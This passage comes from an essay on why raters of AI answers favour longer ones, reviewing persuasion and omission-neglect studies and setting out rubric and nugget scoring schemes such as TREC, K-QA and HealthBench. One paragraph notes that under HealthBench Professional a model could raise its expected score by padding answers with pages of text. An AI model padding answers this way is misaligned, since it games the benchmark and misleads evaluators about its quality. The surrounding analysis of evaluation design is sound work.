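Students who could list little about the subject found the long version more persuasive, while length hardly affected the other students. In the group that knew least, long weak arguments moved opinions further than short strong ones (5.86 against 3.59). Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience that strong arguments tend to be longer, and then use length as a sign of strength when they can't judge the content.

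This is probably the older experiment closest to the problem of padded answers, but its evidence is fairly weak. Length had a statistically significant effect among the students who knew least, but the difference in this effect between the three groups was not significant. Each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students. Students who knew less also tended to be less interested in the topic, so lack of interest, rather than lack of knowledge, may explain why they relied on length.

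Readers who are persuaded by more arguments aren't always using the number as a shortcut. Chaiken (1980) found that readers with a stake in the topic were persuaded more by six arguments than by two. These readers had the most reason to think about the content, and they may have found more of it convincing.

People on the central route also don't necessarily reach correct conclusions. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it. That definition almost guarantees that careful readers will find strong arguments more persuasive. The experiments therefore can't show that a careful rater would notice a factual error.

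In all of these studies, people read one message and reported their own opinion, whereas a rater compares two answers and often has no opinion to change. A closer test would have experts and novices in a subject compare padded and unpadded answers to the same questions. Wu and Aji's study of crowd workers and experts isn't such a test, because the experts had more education but no special knowledge of the everyday questions they judged. If raters do use shortcuts, length is unlikely to be the only one. Scale AI found that users favoured slower-loading answers, which may be another example.

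### When untrained raters favour short answers

Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that being unable to check the content doesn't fully explain why people rely on length. If it did, crowd workers should favour long answers more than specialists do.

Xu and colleagues recruited 13 specialists in seven fields through Upwork, a freelancing website. Each had worked in their field and had at least a bachelor's degree in it. The specialists made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers and explained each choice in a paragraph. Some pairs contained two Reddit answers, and others contained one from Reddit and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers then compared 50 of the specialists' explanations with 50 written by crowd workers for WebGPT, an earlier project, and noted which qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice.

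The specialists gave completeness as a deciding reason twice as often as the crowd workers (12 explanations to 6), and also mentioned factual accuracy more often (36 to 20). The crowd workers were much more likely to give conciseness or specific detail as a deciding reason. Both groups gave ease of understanding most often, at about the same rate.

The difference in how often the two groups mentioned completeness is weak evidence on its own. Even if both groups cared about completeness equally, a gap of 12 to 6 or larger in either direction would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. The specialists' explanations were also about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention completeness, and WebGPT's crowd workers didn't have to explain their choices. The two groups judged different questions, too.

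The result for conciseness is harder to dismiss, because the crowd workers gave conciseness as a reason more often even though a short explanation has less room for any reason. Different questions could still explain this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that untrained raters always want more text.

Xu and colleagues think crowd workers focus on conciseness and specific detail because these are easier to judge than accuracy or completeness. This fits the general idea that raters rely on cues that are easy to judge, but such cues don't always favour the longer answer. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is complete may choose it because it is long and looks thorough, or because it is short and direct. The crowd workers' preference for specific details would often favour a longer answer, too.

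The specialists' preferences varied by field. They chose GPT-3's answer in 90% of comparisons in economics and law, but in history they chose the human answer 75.6% of the time. The human answers in history averaged 356 words, more than in any other field. The history questions were also the longest and most complex, so the historians may have been right to choose those answers, and their choices aren't clear evidence of length bias. In the fields where several specialists judged the same pairs, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how people weigh different qualities when they have to give one overall verdict.

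### Missing content is hard to notice

People who don't use length as a shortcut can still overlook a gap. Psychologists call the tendency to disregard information missing from a description "omission neglect." Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, ran three experiments on how it happens.

In one experiment, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, while others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After the researchers took the comments away, the students listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four the other group had read about. The students who knew most about bicycles showed no reliable difference, although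 there were only 18 of them.

People may treat whatever a description covers as the important part. Someone who reads that air pressure falls with height may take this as the explanation for a lower boiling point and never ask how pressure affects boiling. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also consider Grice's idea that people assume a cooperative speaker mentions what is relevant. They accept that this assumption may contribute but doubt that it is the whole explanation, since knowledgeable people would presumably make it too.

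Another experiment tested whether a list of features helps. Business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100 percentage points of importance among the features on a list. For some students, the list had only those three features and a line for "all other attributes". For others, it also named six more features.

| | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three described features | 80.8% | 34.7% |
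| Rating of the car, from −4 to +4 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| Whether the information was sufficient, from 0 to 9 | 3.90 | 3.12 |

If the students with the short list had judged importance the same way as the others, they would have given about 65% to "all other attributes", but they gave it only 19%. Students also rated the same description of a car much lower once they had seen a list of what they didn't know about the car. This is good evidence that people can overlook missing information even when they would consider it important. It also suggests why a rater may notice a gap only when they have a list of required elements.

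However, people in these experiments were too generous to sparse descriptions. If raters did the same with answers, they would overrate short ones, which often leave more out. Omission neglect can explain why raters overlook the gap in the long incomplete answer, but it can't by itself explain why they would prefer that answer. Length must have some other effect, perhaps making readers less likely to suspect that anything is missing.

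Raters may also miss omissions because they don't have to use the answer. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people detect missing information more often when they are judging something near rather than distant, and when they are thinking concretely. A cook who has to decide how long to boil potatoes at 3,000 metres may quickly discover what an answer lacks, but a rater on the fortieth pair of the day doesn't have to make that decision.

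### What a comparison brings to light

When a rater compares two answers, one can act as a partial list of what the other might contain. In Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' second experiment, students rated a car with three described features at 1.29 when it appeared alone and at 0.66 when it appeared beside another car with six different features. The other car's description reminded them of things that the first left out.

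Two answers can expose each other's gaps in the same way, but the longer one usually exposes more. Suppose answer A makes a points, answer B makes b points, and they have s points in common. A reader who compares them can find a − s points that B lacks and b − s points that A lacks. The difference is

(a − s) − (b − s) = a − b

When a rater compares two answers, the one that makes fewer points appears to have more gaps, however much the two overlap. The long incomplete answer about boiling water makes roughly four points (the boiling point, the lower air pressure, the longer cooking time and the history of the Celsius scale). The short answer makes three, two of which are also in the long one. The short answer therefore appears to lack two things and the long one only one. But the long answer's gap is vapour pressure, the only required element missing from either answer, so a rater who counts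 gaps would choose the wrong answer. Pure padding wouldn't cause this error, because it adds words without adding points.

Research on consumer choice gives some support to the idea that people give quantity more weight when they can compare options. Hsee (1996) asked people about two second-hand music dictionaries from the same year. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and about $20 for the torn one. People who saw both tended to prefer the one with more entries. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains that when people can compare the two, the dictionary with twice as many entries is obviously better and the torn cover seems minor.

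Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call these two situations separate and joint evaluation, and explain the reversal by how easy each attribute is to judge. Most people can't say whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can recognise a torn cover. Raters may find it just as hard to judge whether a 300-word answer covers enough until they see a 30-word answer next to it.

Quantity can also outweigh a flaw that would otherwise put people off. The blog post repeats an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor offence, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they judge each one alone, but choose the first when they compare the two directly. Wu and Aji's crowd workers may have done something similar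 when they rated long answers with serious errors above short correct ones, but they didn't rate the answers separately, so we can't tell whether comparison was responsible.

Comparing two options can lead to a better judgment than seeing one alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of tableware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones, and people who saw both sets recognised this and preferred it. Similarly, a rater who compares two complete answers may correctly notice that the longer one contains something useful. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, treats it as an open question whether either kind of evaluation is reliable.

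Comparison between answers probably isn't the only cause of the length effect. If it were the main cause, the effect should be much weaker when people score one answer at a time, and the limited evidence from language-model answers doesn't fit that prediction very well. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, longer answers predicted higher scores even when raters weren't choosing between two, and Bansal and colleagues' raters seemed to reward dense answers more when scoring them one at a time. Neither study varied length alone, so comparison may still contribute.

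### Expertise and confidence

Raters may also treat a long answer as a sign that its author knows the subject. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that short answers seem less expert, but a language model made all the judgements in that study.

Cho and colleagues had three models answer the opening messages from 200 conversations, once with no instruction about style and several times with an instruction such as "please be concise". Another model, Qwen3-8B, then compared answers written with and without the instruction and chose the more expert one, with no ties allowed. Answers written to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness.

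Some of that loss may be genuine, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out details that show expertise, and Cho and colleagues didn't hold the content constant. Brevity may not explain all of it. Answers written to be "efficient" were also usually shorter than the ordinary ones, but their win rate on expertise was 37.8%. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate on expertise was about 71% instead of 28%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%, so its answers no longer seemed more concise than those it wrote without any instruction. These results are a reason to run the same test with people, but they aren't evidence of how people would respond.

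Wood and colleagues do have evidence about people, though it comes from persuasive messages. Their students rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were longer, by about 0.9 points on a 15-point scale, a difference that was only just significant. As the table above shows, nearly all of the increase came from students who knew a lot about the subject, whose opinions hardly depended on length. Students who knew little were more persuaded by the long version but didn't think its speaker was any more expert. The differences between groups may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that length persuades people by making the speaker seem expert.

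A long explanation might also make readers more confident that they have understood. Readers who notice a gap can fill it in themselves, and Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (2026) that such inferences make people feel they know more than they do. Even a rater who notices the missing step in the long incomplete answer could fill it in from a vague memory that pressure affects boiling, without checking it, and then give the answer credit for explaining it.

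Longer biographies by GPT-4o were slightly less accurate than short ones in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so any extra confidence that comes from length alone would be misplaced. The consumer experiments provide little evidence of how confidence responds to missing information. Students in Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' studies were somewhat less sure of their ratings after seeing a second car or a longer list of features, but neither difference was statistically significant.

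A confident tone can make an answer shorter, since "it is" has fewer words than "I'm not certain, but it may be". If raters reward assertive writing, they may therefore sometimes prefer the shorter answer. An experiment on perceived expertise would need to vary length and tone independently, for example by writing a hedged and an unhedged version of each answer at the same length.

### Views that raters form on the spot

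The explanations so far all assume that raters want something definite from an answer and misjudge whether the answer provides it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of psychology and survey research to argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion from whatever seems relevant at the time.

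PRISM is a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. Among 683 pairs of almost identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) received scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 44 cases where identical exchanges received inconsistent scores. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater probably had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, where the rater could reasonably see the answer in more than one way. For example, one person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. Because the researchers chose only inconsistent ratings, the counts don't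 show how common either problem is among ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of what each rater was thinking.

This research could apply to length, though none of it concerns length directly. A 300-word answer can seem thorough or long-winded, and a 30-word one clear or careless. The rater's impression may depend on the instructions or on the other answer. Raters can also understand the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical to different people. A rater who takes it to mean informative has more reason to choose the longer answer, and could do so quite consistently.

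This might explain why studies of length disagree so much. Wu and Aji's crowd workers favoured longer answers, using criteria that drew their attention to detail. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the answers in each pair were nearly identical, which drew attention to padding, and the majority usually chose the shorter version. The two groups may have wanted similar things from an answer but paid attention to different features. The studies also used different questions and raters, so a fair test would give the same people the same pairs under different instructions.

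Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent scores, and it probably accounts for some of them. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and the type of content. Inattentive raters who choose at random pull the longer answer's share of the vote towards 50%, but with enough votes the better answer still comes out ahead. If many raters judge by the same visible feature, such as length, they err in the same direction, and collecting more votes won't remove those errors.

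## How to write completeness criteria before reading the answers

A rater who lists what an answer must contain before reading any answers has a better basis for judging them than length. These advance criteria are statements that the rater writes from the question alone, much like an examiner's mark scheme, and later marks as met or not met for each answer. The hard part is making the criteria precise enough that a long answer can't meet them just by looking thorough.

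### The procedure

For each question, the rater should:

1. Read the question and none of the answers.
2. Write down who is asking and what they need the answer for.
3. Draft a minimal sufficient answer.
4. Split the draft into required elements.
5. Turn each required element into one criterion that an answer either meets or fails.
6. List useful elements and unwanted material separately.
7. Decide which criteria an answer must meet to pass, and how extra text will count.
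8. Save the list.
9. Mark each answer on its own against the list.
10. Compare the answers.

For the question about boiling water, suppose the rater's draft is the 35-word short answer. The finished list might look like this:

| Part of the list | What the rater writes |
|---|---|
| Asker and use | A school student who wants to understand the reason as well as know the number |
| Required | Says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level (212 °F also counts) |
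| Required | Says that air pressure is lower on a mountain |
| Required | Says that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure, in any wording ("lower pressure makes water boil sooner" is not enough) |
| Useful | Says that food takes longer to cook at high altitude |
| Unwanted | The history of temperature scales, and anything the answer has already said |
| Pass rule | Meets all three required criteria |
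| Extra text | Ignore it when deciding whether an answer passes, and consider it only when comparing two answers that do |

Writing the criteria after reading only the question stops the answers from shaping them. A rater who starts with the long incomplete answer may list cooking times as a criterion and never think of vapour pressure. Similarly, students in a study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues gave extra weight to the bicycle features they had just read about.

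Naming the asker settles what "helpful" means for a question. Two raters who imagine different askers will write different lists, but if each has written down the asker, they can at least see why they disagree. If nobody can tell what the asker needs, it may be better to drop the question. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, building a test from questions that patients had asked doctors on K Health, an online medical service, and keeping only those that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. Of roughly 26,000 candidates, 1,212 remained, including "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" but not "Can this allergic reaction be related to my age?"

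By drafting an answer first, raters find out whether they know enough to judge. Someone who can't write even a short answer can look the subject up or pass the question to someone else before reading two fluent answers that disagree. Drafting is the slowest part of the work. The K-QA physicians spent about 400 hours answering 201 of the questions, or about two hours per question. They could freely use medical reference works but not language models.

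Splitting the draft into statements replaces an overall impression with several smaller judgements, and sorting the statements keeps those that are merely useful off the required list. Even careful experts include more than the question requires. The K-QA physicians' answers averaged only 89 words, but when a second group of doctors split them into 1,589 statements, they classed 697 (44%) as helpful but not essential. In an answer explaining why ringworm itches, the doctors considered three of the four statements essential, and the fourth was a fact about ringworm unrelated to itching. A rater who had turned every sentence of the draft into a requirement would have favoured longer answers from the start.

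A pass rule prevents useful elements from making up for a missing required one. Suppose a rater gives five points for each of the three required elements about boiling water and five for the point about cooking. The short answer earns 15 of the 20 points. The long incomplete answer also earns 15, because the cooking point makes up for the missing condition about vapour pressure. If an answer must meet all three required criteria, the short one passes and the long incomplete one fails. Legal Research Bench has the same all-or-nothing rule. Raters should also decide before reading how extra text will count, since it is easy to call a passage "helpful context" in an answer they like and "padding" in one they don't.

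Saving the list makes later changes visible. Raters often want to revise their criteria once they see real answers, a tendency known as criteria drift. Without a saved copy, nobody can tell which criteria came from the question rather than the answers.

When two answers are marked side by side, the one with fewer points always appears to have more gaps. Marking each answer alone avoids this problem. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on when people find each method useful. In the study, 15 data scientists and engineers refined criteria for a model judge, sometimes for scoring single answers and sometimes for choosing between two. They preferred scoring single answers when they wanted clarity and control over each judgement, and comparing pairs when the criteria were subjective or depended on nuance. This fits checking content first and comparing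 style afterwards, although the participants were specialists supervising a model, not people rating answers themselves.

Once the rater has marked both answers against the criteria, the result is often already clear. If only one answer passes, it wins regardless of length. If both pass, the rater weighs useful elements against unwanted material, then considers clarity and brevity. If neither passes, the rater can still choose the better one but should record that both were incomplete, because the preference alone would not show this.

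For the student, the short answer about boiling water is better than the long incomplete one. The long complete answer is probably better still, since it adds the point about cooking, contains nothing unwanted and explains the physics more slowly. A rater who prefers it to the short answer is choosing the longer answer for a reason they listed before reading either one.

### What a good criterion looks like

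Two raters who know the subject should be able to mark the same answer against a criterion and reach the same verdict. Here are some criteria that would cause trouble, with better versions:

| Weak | Better | What goes wrong with the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| "Explains thoroughly" | "Says that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure" | A long answer looks thorough whether or not it gives the reason |
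| "Appropriately recommends urgent care" | "Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first two sentences" | Each rater has to decide what is appropriate |
| "Recommends typhoid and yellow fever vaccines" | One criterion for each vaccine | An answer can name one vaccine and leave out the other |
| "Recommends ACE inhibitors" and, separately, "Recommends ARBs" | "Recommends either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both" | An answer that wrongly combines the two drugs meets both criteria |

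The weak criterion about urgent care comes from *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), which points out that anyone can read such a sentence but a person or a model still has to interpret it. The drug and vaccine examples come from the guidelines Manes and colleagues gave their doctors. ACE inhibitors and ARBs both treat high blood pressure, and a doctor would prescribe one or the other.

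Under the guidelines, each item in a list gets its own statement if it matters by itself, as each vaccine does for a traveller to Brazil. If the asker doesn't need the whole list, as with ideas for a weekly menu, the items go into a single optional statement. Facts joined by "or" or "if" stay together. Splitting "If lifestyle changes alone don't lower blood pressure, medication may be necessary" produces "Medication is needed to lower blood pressure", which is misleading. Manes and colleagues also warn against irrelevant detail. For example, a criterion about vaccines shouldn't mention that the traveller is flying next month.

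A short note on borderline cases helps too. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) write each criterion with four parts: when it applies, what it covers, where it stops and a neighbouring criterion begins, and some examples. Most everyday criteria don't need all four. But the vapour-pressure criterion is much easier to apply with its note that "lower pressure makes water boil sooner" is not enough, because raters are most likely to disagree about that wording. Stating when a criterion applies matters if the requirement depends on the situation, as with the warning about bleach and vinegar.

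Yoshida and colleagues derive their criteria from comments reviewers had already made on finished texts, whereas this section recommends writing the criteria first. A rater can use their format just as well before reading anything.

Criteria also need to be specific to the question. Dhole and colleagues tested 5 to 14 general criteria per dataset, such as cogency and following instructions. A model judge used them to score pairs of medical answers, one written by a physician and the other by a model told to fit the wrong criteria. The judge scored the physician's answer higher 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also had other models turn the same criteria into computer programs, which leave no room for interpretation, and the best program scored the physician's answer higher 53% of the time.

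Precise rules therefore helped little when the criteria didn't specify what a given patient needed to know. However, this result is about model judges, and the judge's weakness may partly explain it, since a stronger model picked the physician's answer 64% of the time without any criteria. General criteria also worked better on a dataset about argument quality, where the same judge reached 76% and the best program reached 91%.

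### How TREC combined content and length

A pass rule is enough for choosing between two answers, but someone ranking many may want a score. In the early 2000s, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, needed a way to score answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" The scoring method first appeared in a 25-question pilot, which Voorhees describes in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*.

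A human assessor lists facts about the subject, called nuggets. Each nugget must be small enough for the assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. The assessor then marks some nuggets as vital, meaning a good answer must include them. The rest are acceptable but optional, so vital and non-vital nuggets correspond closely to required and useful elements.

The score combines two measures. Recall, R, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. Precision, P, is supposed to measure how much of the answer is worth having. Ideally it would be the share of the answer's facts that are on the assessor's list, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". TREC therefore used length as a rough substitute. An answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces,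 for each nugget it contains, vital or not. If it stays within the allowance, P is 1. If it is longer,

P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which simplifies to the allowance divided by the length. An answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5.

The final score is

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets how much more recall matters than precision. The pilot used a β of 5. In the 2004 test, which Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, β was 3, and the formula becomes 10PR / (9P + R).

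One of the pilot questions was "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. The answer in Voorhees's example contained three nuggets, two of them vital, so R was 2/3 and the allowance was 300 characters. The answer was about 170 characters long, so P was 1 and, with the pilot's β of 5, F was about 0.68. It also contained the meaningless fragment "the name attraction", but the answer was short enough that this didn't reduce the score.

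For the three answers about boiling water, the required elements serve as vital nuggets and the point about cooking as a non-vital one:

| | Short answer | Long incomplete answer | Long complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Non-vital nuggets | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Allowance (characters) | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Length (characters) | 161 | 900 | 900 |
| Recall, R | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
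| Precision, P | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| F, with β = 3 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

For the long incomplete answer, R is 2/3 and P is 300/900, or 1/3. The numerator is 10 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 2.22, and the denominator is 9 × 1/3 + 2/3, or about 3.67. Dividing the two gives 0.61.

The two long answers are the same length, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.89 comes entirely from their content. Most of the gap comes from the missing vital nugget, and a little comes from the allowance, which is 100 characters smaller for the incomplete answer because it contains one fewer nugget. The long complete answer scores 0.11 lower than the short one because of its extra text. Some of that text is the slower explanation that a student might want, but the formula penalizes it the same way as padding.

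### What β decides

The choice of β matters most when a short answer is incomplete and a long one isn't. Take the 25-word version of the short answer, which leaves out vapour pressure. It has 95 characters without spaces and contains two of the three vital nuggets, so R is 2/3 and P is 1. These are the scores of all four answers with different values of β:

| | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
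| Short complete answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25-word incomplete answer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Long complete answer | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long incomplete answer | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

When recall and precision count equally, the incomplete 25-word answer beats the long complete one. The long answer wins once β exceeds about 1.6. At a β of 3, it would have to grow from 900 to more than 2,200 characters before it scored lower than the 25-word answer. A rater who cares about completeness should therefore set β well above 1.6 before reading the answers, because a rater who can adjust it afterwards can often make their preferred answer win.

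The same effect appeared with real systems in the pilot. With a β of 5, the system that wrote the longest answers, at about 1,240 characters, came sixth of eight, and one that wrote about 165 characters came fourth. With lower values of β, the brief system rose to first place and the wordy one fell to last. Voorhees calls 5 arbitrary, and says it reflects both how much importance assessors gave to content and how crude length is as a stand-in for precision.

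Before making any lists, the pilot's assessors scored the answers from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. The two systems they liked best wrote about 940 and 1,120 characters per answer, and the two they liked least wrote about 85 and 34. The same two systems came top and the same two came bottom in the nugget scores, which were based on counting what the answers contained. This suggests that the length effect in the assessors' ratings was mostly justified. The system with the longest answers was never among the favourites. The evidence is only suggestive, because the assessors made their lists after reading and scoring the answers, and the β of 5 used in the nugget scores puts very little weight on length.

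Different assessors gave different scores but ranked the systems similarly. Two people judged every answer in the pilot, and their scores put the eight systems in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Scores for single answers are less reliable than averages over many questions. In 2004, some teams submitted the same answers twice under different names. In one case, the assessors gave the two copies different scores on 12 of the 64 questions, but the average scores differed by only 0.012.

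TREC's timing is a poor model for advance criteria, but a rater can use its scoring with a list written from the question alone. In 2004, TREC's assessors did some research on each subject while writing the questions, but they made the final list of nuggets after reading every answer the systems had submitted. They saw fragments from all the answers in a single list, which probably limited the influence of any one long answer. Still, they had more chances to notice a fact that many systems mentioned than one that every system missed.

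### Who writes the criteria, and when

K-QA is closer to the procedure described here. Six physicians wrote answers from the question alone, and another reviewed them. Six other doctors then split the answers into statements and agreed on which ones a patient had to be told ("Must Have") and which were extra ("Nice to Have"). GPT-4 suggested how to split the physicians' answers, and the doctors corrected about 7% of the statements, but they did not use any model's answers to the questions. The process took about 450 hours and cost $29,500, or roughly $147 per question, and nearly nine-tenths of that went on writing the answers.

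Manes and colleagues score an answer by the share of Must Have statements it contains. They separately count the statements it contradicts, including the optional ones. Length has no effect on either score. The short and long complete answers about boiling water would both get 100%, and the long incomplete one would get 67%.

Longer answers weren't always more complete in K-QA, although a scheme without a length penalty could favour them. Google's Bard wrote 242 words on average, nearly three times as many as the physicians, but included only 62.5% of the Must Have statements. GPT-4 included 57.5% in 63 words. When given three worked examples and told to add relevant information that the patient hadn't asked for, it included 67.7% in 133 words. So more text helped GPT-4 when the instructions directed it towards what the physicians considered essential. GPT-4 also marked the answers, and agreed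 with the majority of three physicians 83% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other.

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and a list of criteria written by physicians for each one. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the design, though not whether the physicians had seen any answers when they wrote the criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Good content earns positive points, and an answer loses points if it matches a negative criterion, such as one describing a dangerous omission. The score is

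points earned or lost / total positive points available

One conversation is about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in its first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never tells the user to call for emergency help. The example answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered its total by 20 points, 10 not earned and 10 deducted, which is more than the 15 available for fluids and a dose. Large negative points can therefore act partly like a pass rule. If an omission has no matching negative criterion, other content can still make up for it.

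*GAPS* (2025) objects that people set HealthBench's point weights by hand, without a clear reason why one element should count for more than another. Its own criteria, positive and negative, come from an automated process that draws on published clinical guidelines, so a reader can check the source of each one. This approach suits medicine, where guidelines exist for many decisions, better than a question such as why onions make people cry.

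The original HealthBench score has no general penalty for length. Individual criteria can penalise an answer for being too long or too brief, and some of the conversations are there specifically to test whether a model gives the right amount of detail. A later version, HealthBench Professional, adds an adjustment that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2000)

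On a scale where 1 is full marks, the length adjustment subtracts 0.0000294 for each character over 2,000, or about 2.9 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters. Answers under 2,000 characters gain a little. KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,400 characters and lost about 7 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 3,100 and lost about 3. After the adjustment, the two models were 16 points apart, and about 4 of those points came from the difference in length.

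TREC's allowance depends on how many nuggets an answer contains, but HealthBench Professional's starts from 2,000 characters for every question, ten times the length of the short answer about boiling water. The penalty is also small compared with the value of a criterion. If a list has 25 positive points in total, meeting a criterion worth 7 adds 28 points out of 100, which offsets the penalty for about 9,500 extra characters. When a model can't predict what the physicians wanted, adding several pages would therefore still raise its expected score if they were likely to contain one more item on the list.

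A list of criteria can also be much longer than the question requires. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases exactly 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians wrote them from the case, clinical guidelines and local practice, and added some general ones on matters such as safety and communication. To find out what a competent answer looks like, the researchers had other physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group mark the answers. The physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, with a median of 9.

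The physicians may have hurried those answers, and most of the pool was still in training. But since their answers scored 34% on the list, it probably contains many elements that are useful but not required. A rater can check for this by marking the draft answer against the finished list. If the draft fails a required criterion, either the draft is incomplete or the criterion isn't required.

Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at 10 criteria because that was the physicians' average. An answer that meets nine or fewer scores zero, and each criterion met from the tenth onwards adds 1/21 of full marks. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all criteria but scored only 32.9% under this rule. The threshold prevents an answer from earning credit for meeting only a few criteria, but it doesn't require any particular one, so an answer can reach 10 and still lack the fact that the patient most needed. The models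 met general criteria, which recur across many cases, 60.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for criteria about the medical content of the case. A list with more general criteria would have made their answers look more complete.

The schemes compare as follows:

| | Who writes the criteria | When | Treatment of extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2004 | The assessor | After reading all the answers, with notes from earlier research | Precision falls beyond 100 characters per nugget |
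| K-QA | Physicians | Before any model answers the question | No penalty |
| HealthBench | Physicians | Not clear from Ravichandran and colleagues' account | Only through individual criteria |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | Not clear from the KMed-31B report | About 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters over 2,000 |
| GAPS | An automated process | From clinical guidelines, independently of the answers | No general penalty described |
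| ClinConsensus | Physicians | From the case and guidelines, before marking | No penalty |

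## What criteria written in advance correct and where they fail

Criteria written in advance should reduce length bias, but this is still mostly an inference. None of the studies discussed so far gave such criteria to some raters, withheld them from others, and compared how often each group chose a longer but worse answer.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Raters would compare pairs like the short answer about boiling water and the long incomplete one. Before reading the answers, one group would write criteria from the question, and a second group would think about the question for the same amount of time without writing, because the extra thought might help by itself. If the second group chose the long incomplete answer 60% of the time and the first group 50%, a trial with about 385 independent judgements per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual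 5% significance level.

In one experiment, a list of missing features made Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' students more critical of a car. In another, separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language did not significantly help Wu and Aji's crowd workers. One possible explanation is that the list named what was missing, while raters given a heading such as "helpfulness" must work out what a helpful answer contains. If so, criteria written in advance will help only when they name the content that a particular question requires.

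### Criteria from people and criteria from models

The clearest numbers on question-specific criteria come from model judges. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. It selected pairs that were hard to judge because the instruction was complicated, the reasoning contained hidden mistakes, or the worse answer looked better. In the last group, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident.

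Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing either answer. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on and removing any that were subjective or unnecessary. Most final lists had four to six criteria.

Each model judge chose between the two answers under three conditions. It had no criteria, criteria it had written itself from the instruction, or the human criteria. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human choice:

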